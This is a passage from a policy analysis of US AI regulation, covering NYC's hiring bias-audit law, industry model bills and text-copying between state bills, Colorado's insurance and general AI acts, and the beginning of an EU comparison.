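Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports posted by 18 employers and notices posted by 13. The researchers could not conclude that evasion was widespread, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending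 on how they describe their hiring process. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, had no such tool, or decided that the law did not apply, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and, by early November 2024, had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, although an industry report says that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and some audits used made-up applicants with randomly generated scores.

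In Wright's sample, 96 percent of the impact ratios were above 0.8, while Gerchick found that 53 percent of audits contained at least one below 0.8. Both results can hold because each audit has many ratios. If each ratio independently had a 4 percent chance of falling below 0.8, 56 percent of audits with 20 ratios would contain at least one below that level.

The unpublished results may well be worse, because an employer with a bad audit has a good reason not to post it. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost much more.

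The city did little to change that calculation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 possible violations that it had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In a statement reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), he said the department struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, the same problem Wright and colleagues had described a year and a half earlier.

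The department promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the New York City Council ordered a study of how the tools affect employees.

### Did the audit become a template?

Other legislatures were willing to regulate AI at work. Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* found that employment was the only area where a significant share of bills had become law. New Jersey legislators proposed a similar bias audit in December 2022 but did not pass it that session.

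Illinois took a different approach when it amended its Human Rights Act in 2024. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring, promotion, discipline or firing. They also may not use zip codes as a stand-in for such groups, and they must tell people that they use AI. The zip code ban addresses the same problem that the insurer's postal code surcharge raises, though the traditional cost test in insurance law permits that surcharge.

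California's Civil Rights Council applied the state's existing discrimination law to automated decision systems in rules that took effect in October 2025. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. They do not have to test their tools for bias, but testing, or the lack of it, can count as evidence in a discrimination case.

| | Illinois, 2019 | New York City, 2021 | Illinois, 2024 | California, 2025 |
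|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to applicants | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Applicant's consent | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | No | Every year | No | No, but testing can be evidence |
| Published results | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on discriminatory effects | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Neither Illinois nor California adopted New York City's audit requirement. Illinois shares only a notice requirement with the city, and it first required notice two years before the city did. California gave bias testing a role but let employers decide whether to test. Both states relied mainly on civil rights law, which is much older than AI hiring tools and also gave the city its way of measuring bias. Civil rights law explains the similarities better than copying from the city does.

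Lawmakers have also written AI rules that go beyond hiring. A California bill, SB 947, would ban employers from using automated systems as the sole basis for firing workers, according to PYMNTS. Connecticut's SB 5, enacted in 2026, includes provisions on both hiring and the most advanced AI models.

The audit's poor record may have discouraged legislators, since the first compliance studies appeared before Illinois acted in August 2024. Software companies had also begun to promote an alternative.

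### Workday's bill

Workday sells personnel software to more than half of the Fortune 500. In early 2024 the news site The Record obtained a confidential model bill, a ready-made text for legislatures to adapt, that the company had been offering to state legislators. According to The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, bills introduced that January and February in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington closely resembled central parts of the model bill.

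Workday's bill replaced the independent audit with an impact assessment that the company making or using the tool could carry out itself. It also covered only tools "specifically developed and marketed", or modified, to be the "controlling factor" in a decision. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called this a loophole that "swallows the entire law", because an employer could say that a person made the final decision. Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those for which an informed person remains accountable, and that impact assessments were a proven tool.

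New York City's rules have a similar gap, since they exempt a tool that is only one factor among several. The city may have influenced Workday's bill by requiring an outside audit, which the company wanted to avoid. But Workday says it has worked on AI regulation since 2019, and it might have preferred self-assessment anyway.

The drafting of these bills is unusually well documented. Connecticut senator James Maroney said he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill. The Washington sponsor, Clyde Shavers, said he had worked with Workday and other companies and had talked to a California legislator about a similar bill. Workday said it was pleased to have contributed to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill in California. The company denied lobbying on the subject in Illinois or Rhode Island, so its text may have reached those states through other legislators. Workday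 had presented its ideas to a multi-state working group, run by Maroney, that tried to make states' AI bills consistent.

But the definition may not have originated with Workday. Bauer-Kahan had introduced an earlier bill with a similar definition, AB 331, in January 2023, and Workday could have borrowed from it before others copied the company's version. None of the six bills became law that year.

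### Searching 1,804 bills

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University released a much larger search in January 2026. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, collected 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions, 1,564 from the states and Washington, D.C., and 240 from Congress. Legislators had introduced them between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. The researchers looked for text from three model bills:

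- Workday's draft
- the Online Civil Rights Act, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law
- the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses

The researchers split each text into sentences and compared those of at least ten words. The similarity score falls with every character that someone would have to insert or delete to turn one sentence into the other. For example, replacing 15 characters in a 100-character sentence takes 15 deletions and 15 insertions. That is 30 edits out of the two sentences' combined 200 characters, so the score is 85 percent. They called a bill highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80 percent or more.

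| Model bill | When it became public | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | March 2024 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Lawyers' Committee | December 2023 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| ALEC | August 2024 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The matches come to at most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or 1.4 percent. That share understates the model texts' reach, because most of the bills are about other things, such as deepfakes or task forces. A better comparison is with the 319 bills that would regulate AI systems to protect consumers. If all 21 matches with the Workday and Lawyers' Committee texts are among those bills, they make up about 7 percent of them.

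Each model's matches came from different places. The nine Workday matches were all state bills, three of them from Illinois and two from California. Five of the twelve Lawyers' Committee matches were bills in Congress, including the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which follows the model almost sentence by sentence but leaves out a part on data security. The ALEC matches came from Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah, none of which had a bill similar to either of the other two models. CWA, a union, published a rival model, *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), after the search had ended.

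Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and advocacy against the Workday bill may partly explain why its matches fell from five to one. This is plausible, since the drop came after The Record's article. However, the researchers were not neutral, because the ACLU had criticized Workday's model and endorsed the AI Civil Rights Act.

The short 2025 sample may have contributed too, but matches with the Lawyers' Committee bill rose in the same months. Legislators were also losing interest in broad AI laws and turning to narrower ones about transparency, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025). With only six bills, chance could also explain the difference. If legislators were equally likely to introduce a matching bill in either year, six bills would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22 percent of the time.

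The search confirmed five of The Record's six bills and added one from Oklahoma. It missed Connecticut's SB 2, in which The Record had found key language that matched Workday's almost verbatim. Pham and colleagues don't explain why, but their method suggests several possible reasons. They used only the latest version of each bill, and Maroney was still revising SB 2 when The Record wrote about it. They also trimmed bills of more than 5,000 words to the passages around certain keywords, leaving an average of 23 percent of the text. A bill can also copy the most important definition in a model without copying ten of its sentences.

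Some of the dates are also odd. Four bills from 2023 resemble a model that the Lawyers' Committee didn't release until that December. Perhaps the committee borrowed from the bills, or both borrowed from something older. Legislators could also have introduced the bills in 2023 and added the matching text later. ALEC finished its model in August 2024, after most legislatures had ended their sessions, so the two matches from that year may be its sources. Pham and colleagues raise the same problem with Workday's 2023 matches and say they cannot tell who influenced whom.

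### Copying between states

*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper presented in April 2026, compared more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025 with one another. It reports that copying between states is rare and mostly limited to definitions, while repetition within a state is common. The paper is available only as a two-sentence summary, which gives no scores or thresholds.

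The paper is probably based on Kim's 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, which has a matching sample. Kim found that legislators often reintroduced their own state's bills in later sessions or filed duplicates in the same session. Some similarity between states came from a shared way of talking about AI. Kim concludes that similar text often reflects legislative routine and signaling more than the spread of a policy.

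Both searches found little copying, but Kim's result shows a weakness in the ACLU's threshold. If states mostly copy definitions, a test that requires ten matching sentences will miss much of what they copy. Even a short definition can be important. In Workday's bill, a few words about the "controlling factor" determined whether the rest of the bill applied to an employer.

### A school template

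Copying is much clearer in state guidance on AI in schools. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,539 pages of guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico. State education departments write this nonbinding guidance to advise schools. Oregon published the first such document in August 2023.

The main outside source was TeachAI, an initiative that the nonprofit Code.org helped launch. Twenty-eight of the 36 documents cite it. Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word, and Utah and West Virginia adapted it. Across the documents, Memon and colleagues counted 6,239 shared ten-word phrases. There was less copying than this count suggests, because the phrases overlap and a single copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them. They also found 88 pairs of nearly identical sentences.

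Fewer documents (21) cite another state, usually without taking any text from it. Only eight of the 61 citations between states acknowledge borrowing something specific. For example, Wisconsin presents some material as "borrowed from" Washington, and North Dakota built on North Carolina's plan for introducing AI.

States that published early had an advantage, but it did not guarantee many citations. Oregon, North Carolina and Washington are among the most cited, while only four states cite California, which published second. One of the researchers, Shahan Ali Memon, helped write Washington's guidance, though counting citations leaves little room for favoritism.

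Shared sources explain some of the similarity. Thirty-five of the documents cover data privacy, and 29 cite the same federal law on student records. Geography explains very little, since states in the same region had no more sources in common than states far apart. But neither federal law nor the arrival of ChatGPT, which every state was reacting to, can explain Wyoming's word-for-word copying.

### Does low attention make copying easier?

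The contrast between schools and hiring fits the theory that business and other organized groups have more influence when the public pays little attention. Education departments could publish advice without a legislative vote. In hiring, Workday's text lost support after a reporter exposed it and advocates objected.

But parents and teachers often argue about AI in schools, even if few of them read state guidance. Attention to a subject does not guarantee attention to the text that governs it. No guidance document lists a parent among its contributors, and only five states involved students.

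A shortage of staff could produce the same pattern. Gray and co-authors (2018) compared the text of laws on 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014. Less professional legislatures, which give lawmakers fewer resources, copied more from earlier adopters. Nou and Nyarko suspected a similar cause when federal agencies copied more in 2017. Memon and colleagues also think limited time and expertise may explain the reliance on TeachAI. They found no clear relationship between school spending and the topics a state covered, but they did not test whether poorer states copied more text.

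Low attention did not create demand for the Illinois interview law in other states, though it passed without opposition and was short enough for any legislature to copy. Maryland did require applicants' consent to facial recognition in job interviews in 2020, but even Illinois left consent out of its broader 2024 law.

### What matching text can prove

Text matching is good at finding bills that may have influenced one another. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, proposed it as a way to measure how similar the policies in two bills are, because nobody can read all the bills that state legislatures produce. Langehennig and Roney (2026), for example, found 3,124 AI bills among about 1.45 million state bills.

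However, two bills with a high score can still set different policies, because changing "shall" to "shall not" in a long sentence reverses its meaning but barely affects the score. These searches can also miss influence, since a legislator could take the idea of a bias audit from New York City and write it in entirely new words.

A score also can't show who copied from whom. Establishing that requires reliable dates and some record of the drafting, such as Maroney's account of receiving Workday's model or Wisconsin's acknowledgment of Washington. Even where the source is certain, the copying may have changed little. Without TeachAI's template, Wyoming's education department might have published the same advice about privacy and cheating in its own words.

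The template effect is therefore strong in school guidance and in several failed hiring bills, but weak for the bias audit. Much of the text in the school guidance and those bills came from a nonprofit or a company rather than an earlier rule, so the copying is poor evidence that the order of rules mattered. The vocabulary effect is probably more important than the number of matches suggests, because legislators seem to copy definitions more readily than anything else.

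New York City's early hiring law created work for private auditors, of which Gerchick and colleagues counted 11, but gave the city's own department little capacity to find violations. The early hiring laws produced no obvious carve-out, perhaps because employers in general are not a regulated industry with its own supervisor to defend.

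## Colorado: an insurance law, then a general law, then its repeal

Colorado is the closest thing to a test of whether order matters. Its legislature regulated insurers' use of outside data and algorithms in 2021, passed a general law covering high-risk AI in most other fields in 2024, and voted in 2026 to replace the general law with a much lighter one. The insurance law remains in force. One state can't settle the question, because nobody knows what its legislature would have done without the insurance law. But Colorado's bills, amendments and votes are public, and the insurers' lobbyists wrote down how they won their exemption.

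### The 2021 insurance law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly on grounds such as race, religion, sex or disability. The ban covers the use of outside consumer data and of algorithms and predictive models that rely on it. Outside data means anything an insurer uses to supplement traditional information about a customer. Examples include credit scores, social media habits, purchases, education and court records.

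The bill was debated openly, unlike the bank guidance on models, which came out of quiet "board room" politics. It passed the Senate 21 to 14 and the House 41 to 23, according to the official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). The Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition protested in testimony published by the Colorado General Assembly (2021) that legislators had removed disability from the bill, but the final law includes disability.

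Colorado kept the phrase "unfair discrimination" but added a test of group outcomes to the traditional cost test. The term now includes using outside data or a model that correlates with a protected characteristic and leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for people who share it, if that outcome exceeds "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice". That practice includes losses and underwriting costs.

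Suppose members of group A cost a car insurer $800 a year each in claims and members of group B cost $1,000. The insurer uses a score based on shopping habits, which correlates with group membership, and charges A an average of $1,000 and B an average of $1,400. B's claims are only 25 percent higher, so the insurer would pass if it charged B $250 more than A. The actual gap is $400, and the extra $150 is probably unfair discrimination under Colorado's definition.

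An insurer that charges more in some postal codes could also pass. In the earlier postal code example, if the two areas were the same size, B's members would pay about 6 percent more than A's on average, much less than the 25 percent difference in their claims. The definition therefore tests outcomes but includes the industry's cost test. It does not specify how large an excess matters or how to measure it.

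Legislators also protected some established practices. Life insurers do not have to test medical history or other traditional factors unless they combine them with outside data in a model. Title insurance and most commercial policies are exempt, and insurers do not have to ask customers their race.

### From life insurance to car and health insurance

The statute left the details to the insurance commissioner, who had to consult insurers, agents and consumer representatives before making rules for any type of insurance. The commissioner also had to hold separate meetings for different types of insurance and consider how the rules would affect insurers' solvency. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *You're Invited* announced the first meeting, on life insurance underwriting, for February 17, 2022.

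The resulting rule for life insurers, Regulation 10-1-1, took effect in November 2023. It required them to set up a governance and risk management system for outside data and models and to report regularly to the division. The division proposed extending these duties to car and health insurers in December 2024 and adopted the final amendments on August 20, 2025, according to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025). The Casualty Actuarial Society notes that the extension explicitly covers telematics, which is data on how a customer drives.

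The newly covered insurers had to submit a progress report by December 1, 2025 and comply by July 1, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). The compliance deadline came almost exactly five years after the governor signed the law. The title of the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) names life, private car and health insurers, so home insurers are still subject to the statute's general ban but not to these detailed duties.

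The division has moved more slowly on testing rules than on governance rules. In September 2023 it published a draft rule under which life insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses and compare approval rates and premiums between groups. Differences of five percentage points in approvals or 5 percent in premiums would lead to further tests. AAIS's *Colorado Amends 3 CCR 702-10* (2025), an alert from an insurance advisory organization, describes car insurers' duties as partly dependent on the division's quantitative testing requirements. It is unclear whether the division has adopted final testing rules for any type of insurance. If it has not, insurers have governance frameworks for finding unfair discrimination but no official way to measure it, which limits the frameworks' usefulness.

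### The general act of 2024

In SB24-205, the Colorado General Assembly regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected someone's access to, or the cost or terms of, education, work, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could change the outcome.

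The act required developers (firms that make AI systems) and deployers (firms that use them on people) to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. It defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as age, race or disability. A firm that met the act's specific requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

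The general law required deployers to have a risk management program and an impact assessment of each high-risk system, or of a set of comparable systems. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, data, performance, known limits and monitoring, and analyze the risk of discrimination. Deployers had to repeat the assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. They also had to warn people before a high-risk system influenced a decision about them. After an adverse decision, they had to give the main reasons and offer a chance to correct the data and appeal.

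If a deployer discovered that its system had discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general, who alone could enforce the act. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the program and the impact assessment if they did not train the system on their own data and met other conditions.

### Where the text came from

Little of the general law came from the insurance law. Snow and Furman (2024), in *Less Drama, More Substance*, say that the act mirrored Connecticut's SB 2, which died that year. Both are lawyers at Hall & Evans, a firm that lobbied for the insurance industry in Colorado. The timetable supports their account. Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez introduced the bill on April 10, 2024, four weeks before the session ended, and a committee first took it up on April 24. Legislators could hardly have built such a long bill from the insurance law in the time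 left.

Some of the act's wording can be traced further back. The act excluded systems for "a narrow procedural task" and systems that detect deviations from earlier decision-making patterns without replacing a human assessment. The EU AI Act has nearly identical exceptions, and both laws include an unusual clause on changes fixed in advance. Colorado's definition of an AI system closely follows the one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which the EU had also used. All of this may have reached Colorado through Connecticut's bill.

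The general law drew on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) more for a standard than for wording. It required a deployer's risk program to be reasonable in light of NIST's AI framework, a similar international standard or another recognized framework. A firm that followed one of these and found and fixed its own violation had a defense in court.

Credit and privacy law, both older fields, also influenced the act. It required deployers to disclose the "principal reason or reasons" for an adverse decision, wording very close to that of federal rules on credit denials. It also used the idea of a decision with a "legal or similarly significant effect", which is standard in privacy law, and referred directly to Colorado's 2021 general privacy statute.

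By contrast, the insurance law's most distinctive terms, such as "external consumer data and information source" and "predictive model", do not appear in the general act. The laws also list different protected groups. The insurance law names sexual orientation and gender identity but not age, while the general act names age, veteran status and limited English but covers sexual orientation only through a catch-all phrase. Both laws require a form of risk management and consider effects on groups, but so did many other texts by 2024. The general act's text therefore shows almost no sign that its drafters used the insurance law as a model.

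### Exemptions for insurers and banks

The insurance law appears in the general act mainly as a reason to exempt insurers. Rodriguez's original bill would have made insurers answer to the attorney general for uses of data that the insurance division already regulated. According to Snow and Furman, industry lobbyists got most insurers exempted because the legislature had passed the 2021 law.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024) contains the wording they obtained. This wording replaced nine lines of the Senate-passed version, probably an earlier clause on the same subject. Under the new text, an insurer was "in full compliance" with the general act if it was subject to the 2021 law and any rules under it. The same applied to the developer of an AI system that an insurer used. The final act repeated this clause, changing only a section number.

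Lobbyists have an interest in exaggerating their success, but these lobbyists also credited the earlier law. The text of the general law supports their account, because its exemption depends on the insurance law, which it cites by section number.

Banks got a weaker clause. A bank or credit union counted as fully compliant only if its supervisor examined it under published guidance on high-risk AI that was at least as strict as the act. The guidance also had to require regular audits for compliance with discrimination law and action against any algorithmic discrimination. SR 11-7 left discrimination to other laws, so it probably would not have met this standard on its own, and neither would its looser replacement, SR 26-2. The bank also had to prove that it qualified.

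This difference is good evidence that the content of an earlier rule mattered. Banks had a much longer history of model oversight than insurers, but insurers were already subject to a state law on algorithmic discrimination, the same subject as the general act. Legislators could point to that law and treat the problem as solved for insurers.

### Delays, a markup and a lawsuit

Governor Jared Polis signed the act on May 17, 2024, and stated his reservations in a letter. The act's main duties were to begin on February 1, 2026. Legislators failed to agree on a revision in the regular session of 2025, and in a special session that August they delayed the duties until June 30, 2026.

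The Colorado General Assembly also published an industry markup of the signed act, apparently from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group. The markup would have limited high-risk systems to those specifically designed or modified to make consequential decisions. Workday's model bill had similarly focused on a tool's intended purpose. Under the markup, an AI output would have had to alter a decision, not just be capable of altering it. The markup would also have removed the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general.

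However, the markup kept the duty of care and the yearly impact assessment, both of which legislators later dropped. It also did not change the clauses for insurers and banks. This group of software companies, at least, wanted to narrow the act's coverage more than to abolish its central duties.

In December 2025 President Trump singled out Colorado's act in an order against state AI laws and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states. A working group that Polis had convened published a draft replacement in March 2026. In April Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued in federal court to block the 2024 act, arguing mainly that the act violated the company's freedom of speech. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, objecting that the act's definition of discrimination made an exception for efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

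### The replacement

Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB26-189, on May 1, 2026, and Polis signed it on May 14. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The 2021 insurance law had taken four months and divided both chambers.

The new act concerns automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which processes personal data to make, guide or assist decisions about individuals. Its main duties apply when the technology materially influences a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This test differs from the 2024 one and resembles the industry markup. Unlike the 2024 act, the new act does not cover legal services.

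The Colorado General Assembly dropped the duty of care, the risk management program, the impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. In their place are mostly duties to inform people:

- Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data trained it and what its known limits are.
- Deployers must notify people that they use the technology, which they can do with a prominent public notice.
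- Within 30 days of an adverse decision, deployers must explain it and the technology's role in it.
- People can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".
- Both kinds of firm must keep records for at least three years.

Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Discrimination claims go through the state's existing civil rights laws, and courts divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault. A contract cannot shift a developer's share of liability to an employer or landlord that used the product as intended.

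These duties begin on January 1, 2027. The act has no clause suspending the 2024 duties between June 30, 2026 and that date, so on a literal reading they applied for those six months. Only the attorney general could enforce them, and the legislature had already voted to replace them.

### Four firms under both acts

The table compares firms' positions under the two general acts to show the effect of the older sector rules.

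| Firm | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Car insurer | In full compliance because of the 2021 insurance law | In compliance for insurance, but not for hiring |
| Bank | In full compliance only if its supervisor's guidance was strict enough | Covered, but a federal credit notice can also serve as the state notice |
| Maker of an FDA-cleared device | Exempt for that device | Exempt for that device, apart from the rules on liability for discrimination |
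| Employer | Reasonable care, risk program, impact assessments, notices and appeals | Notices, explanations, corrections, human review and records |

Suppose the car insurer prices policies with driving data from a phone app and uses another program to rank job applicants. The 2024 exemption was not limited to insurance business, so on its plain wording the insurer would have been in full compliance for both programs. That would have been strange, because insurance rules do not deal with hiring. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2026), which Rodriguez sponsored, treats insurers subject to the 2021 law as compliant "in the practice of insurance", and another clause specifies that their hiring is not exempt.

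A job applicant the insurer rejects will therefore be entitled to an explanation, but a customer whose premium jumps because of the driving data will have no such right under the general act. The legislature authorized the insurance commissioner to write rules on notices to customers but did not require any. Because the exemption depends on the 2021 law and not on Regulation 10-1-1, a home insurer apparently qualifies even though the regulation does not cover it. A title insurer has to explain its adverse decisions because it is outside the 2021 law.

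A bank that uses a credit model to reject a loan applicant has no general exemption under the 2026 act, but federal law already requires it to send the applicant a notice. If that notice also contains what Colorado requires, the bank does not have to send another. The bank can add a short statement to the federal notice saying that the model influenced the decision and that the applicant can ask for more information. A nonbank online lender can do the same, even though the 2024 exemption covered only banks, credit unions and their affiliates.

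The device maker sells a program that flags bleeding on brain scans. The 2024 act did not apply to systems the FDA had approved or cleared. The 2026 exemption covers any medical device "subject to oversight" by the FDA, which probably includes low-risk devices that the agency never reviews individually. Most of the hospital's duties are also gone. The 2024 act exempted health organizations covered by federal privacy law only for recommendations that were not high-risk and that needed a health professional to carry them out. In 2026 these organizations became exempt from nearly all the rules except those on hiring, though they must give patients a general notice and explain automated decisions about financial assistance.

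A warehouse company with 200 workers might rent a program to rank job applicants and discover that it favors younger people. The 2024 act would have required the company to have an impact assessment that considered this risk and to report the problem to the attorney general within 90 days. The 2026 act requires neither. A rejected applicant can ask for a human review and can sue under existing discrimination law, but first has to suspect that age was the reason.

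A company with 40 workers might have avoided the 2024 act's program and assessment. The 2026 act has no exemption for small firms, so that company would have much the same duties to applicants as the warehouse company.

### A health law that refers to both

The legislature kept building on the insurance law after voting to replace the general one. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) became law on June 2, 2026. It restricts AI in utilization review, the process health insurers use to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. AI can help approve treatment quickly, but an insurer cannot deny treatment on medical grounds until a qualified professional has reviewed the case. The AI system must consider the patient's own medical information and may not rely solely on data about groups.

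Health insurers must also keep audit logs and other records showing that they comply with both the new law and the 2021 insurance law. The reference to the 2021 law works because that section is still in place. The new law also defines "artificial intelligence system" by pointing to the subsection where the 2024 act defined that term, but SB26-189, signed nineteen days earlier, uses the same subsection to define ADMT. The new law and SB26-189 both take effect on January 1, 2027, so the reference will point to the wrong definition from the first day.

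The two definitions could cover different programs. A simple program that rejects claims with certain billing codes could be automated decision-making technology (ADMT), because it uses personal data and computation to make a decision. It might not have been an AI system under the 2024 definition, which required the system to infer how to produce its output.

The opposite could happen with chatbots. The health law forbids insurers to cover psychotherapy conducted by an AI system. But a therapy chatbot may not produce decisions about anyone, and the ADMT definition excludes some chatbots that are not meant for consequential decisions. If a court applied that definition literally, insurers might be allowed to cover the chatbot therapy that legislators wanted to exclude. A court could instead use the ordinary meaning of "artificial intelligence".

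A similar ban for the state's public health programs has a separate error, a reference to a subsection of the health law that defines a type of behavioral health organization. The legislature can easily correct both errors, but they show that a sector law can depend on a general one, as well as the reverse. The health law took its vocabulary from the newer general act and its record-keeping standard from the older insurance law, and only the reference to the insurance law still works.

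### Staff and money

The state provided little new money for either the insurance law or the new general act. According to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2021), the legislature's official estimate of the insurance law's cost, the law required no appropriation. The insurance division would consult the industry, write rules and investigate complaints within its existing budget. Outside examiners would check compliance during ordinary market conduct examinations, and insurers would pay them directly.

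The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the 2026 act and assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post, or about two days a week. The department has to write rules on explanations, corrections and human review by January 1, 2027, after public comment and at least one hearing. It then has to enforce the act against lenders, landlords, schools and employers across the state.

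The attorney general received more new money than the insurance division, but the division already had the power to examine the companies it supervised. The 2021 law explicitly let it examine their algorithms and required them to cooperate. The attorney general will probably have to rely more on complaints, even though many people will not know that software affected a decision about them.

The fiscal note is a forecast, so it does not show how many people have since worked on the insurance rules. The rules took five years to reach car and health insurers, which suggests that the division's capacity was limited too, although the required meetings with each part of the industry also took time. The division's advantage came mostly from powers that insurance regulators had long before 2021. The early AI law gave the division a reason to use those powers on algorithms.

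### Order, lobbying and federal pressure

Lobbying is the most obvious rival explanation for the insurers' exemption. Insurers would surely have asked for one even without the 2021 law, and they might have got it. Health bodies won a broad exemption in 2026 based on their status under a 1996 federal privacy law, and the device exemption rests on general FDA oversight. Neither exemption depended on an earlier Colorado AI law. Having an established regulator may therefore matter more than having the first AI rule.

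But the earlier rules explain the form of the exemptions better than lobbying does. The insurers' clause applies to companies subject to the 2021 law and leaves out title insurers, which that law does not cover. Banks also had lobbyists and a powerful regulator, but in 2024 they got only a conditional exemption. The best explanation is that lobbying created the demand for exemptions, and existing rules determined which ones legislators could easily defend.

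Litigation and federal pressure explain more about the fate of the general act. The replacement removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the exception for diversity that the Justice Department had attacked. But the lawsuit cannot have started the retreat, because the legislature had postponed the act the previous August and the governor's working group had published its draft in March. The December order came before the draft and may have influenced it. Business opposition and the governor's doubts go back to 2024, so the legislature might well have weakened the act without federal action.

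The order of Colorado's laws probably made little difference to the repeal. It may have helped the general act pass, since the exemption for insurers gave a well-organized industry less reason to fight the bill. The exemption also gave insurers little reason to care whether the act survived. Neither effect is easy to confirm from the votes.

The insurance law may have survived for reasons other than its age. It covers one industry, preserves the cost test and keeps the documents insurers submit confidential. The federal McCarran-Ferguson Act also usually prevents general federal statutes from displacing state insurance law.

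Even so, Colorado provides some of the best evidence of path dependence in the strict sense. When legislators decided to repeal the act that created the insurers' exemption, they wrote a narrower version of the exemption into the replacement. If they now repealed the 2021 law, insurers would lose the basis for their exemption and the health law would lose part of its record-keeping standard. Insurers therefore have a reason to defend a law that regulates them. The legislature could still undo all of this with a single bill, but each new reference to the 2021 law adds another provision that the bill would have to fix.

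The carve-out effect is clearly the strongest of the four in Colorado. The capacity effect is moderate, because the insurance division could apply its existing powers to algorithms years before the attorney general had any comparable task. The template effect is strong within insurance, where the life insurance rule became the rule for car and health insurers, but nearly absent from the general acts. Insurance vocabulary hardly spread either, as the 2021 law's definition of unfair discrimination stayed within insurance and the general acts took their terms from the EU, privacy law and credit law.

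## Other orders: the European Union, China and countries without a general AI law

Colorado regulated insurers' algorithms first and then tried a general law. The European Union wrote a general AI law before most of its industries had AI rules. China has regulated one kind of AI after another, and many other countries have no general AI law. If the order of rules matters as much as Colorado's exemptions suggest, a place that started with a general law should rely less on industry rules and give those industries fewer exemptions.

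### A law built like a toy-safety law

The EU borrowed heavily too, but from product-safety law. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) traced much of the draft's wording to a 2008 decision that set out a common framework for product-safety laws. The approach behind that decision dates from 1985 and covers goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) counts 29 directives in the framework, most of them for specific products.

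Suppose a company makes toy trampolines. EU law sets general safety goals, called "essential requirements", and the company carries out a conformity assessment to check that its trampoline meets them. It could interpret the goals itself, but it will usually follow EN 71-14, a technical standard for trampolines, because the law then presumes that the trampoline complies. The company then puts the CE mark on the trampoline and can sell it anywhere in the EU. Makers of some riskier products also need the approval of a "notified body", usually a private certification firm. National market surveillance authorities can check products after they go on sale.

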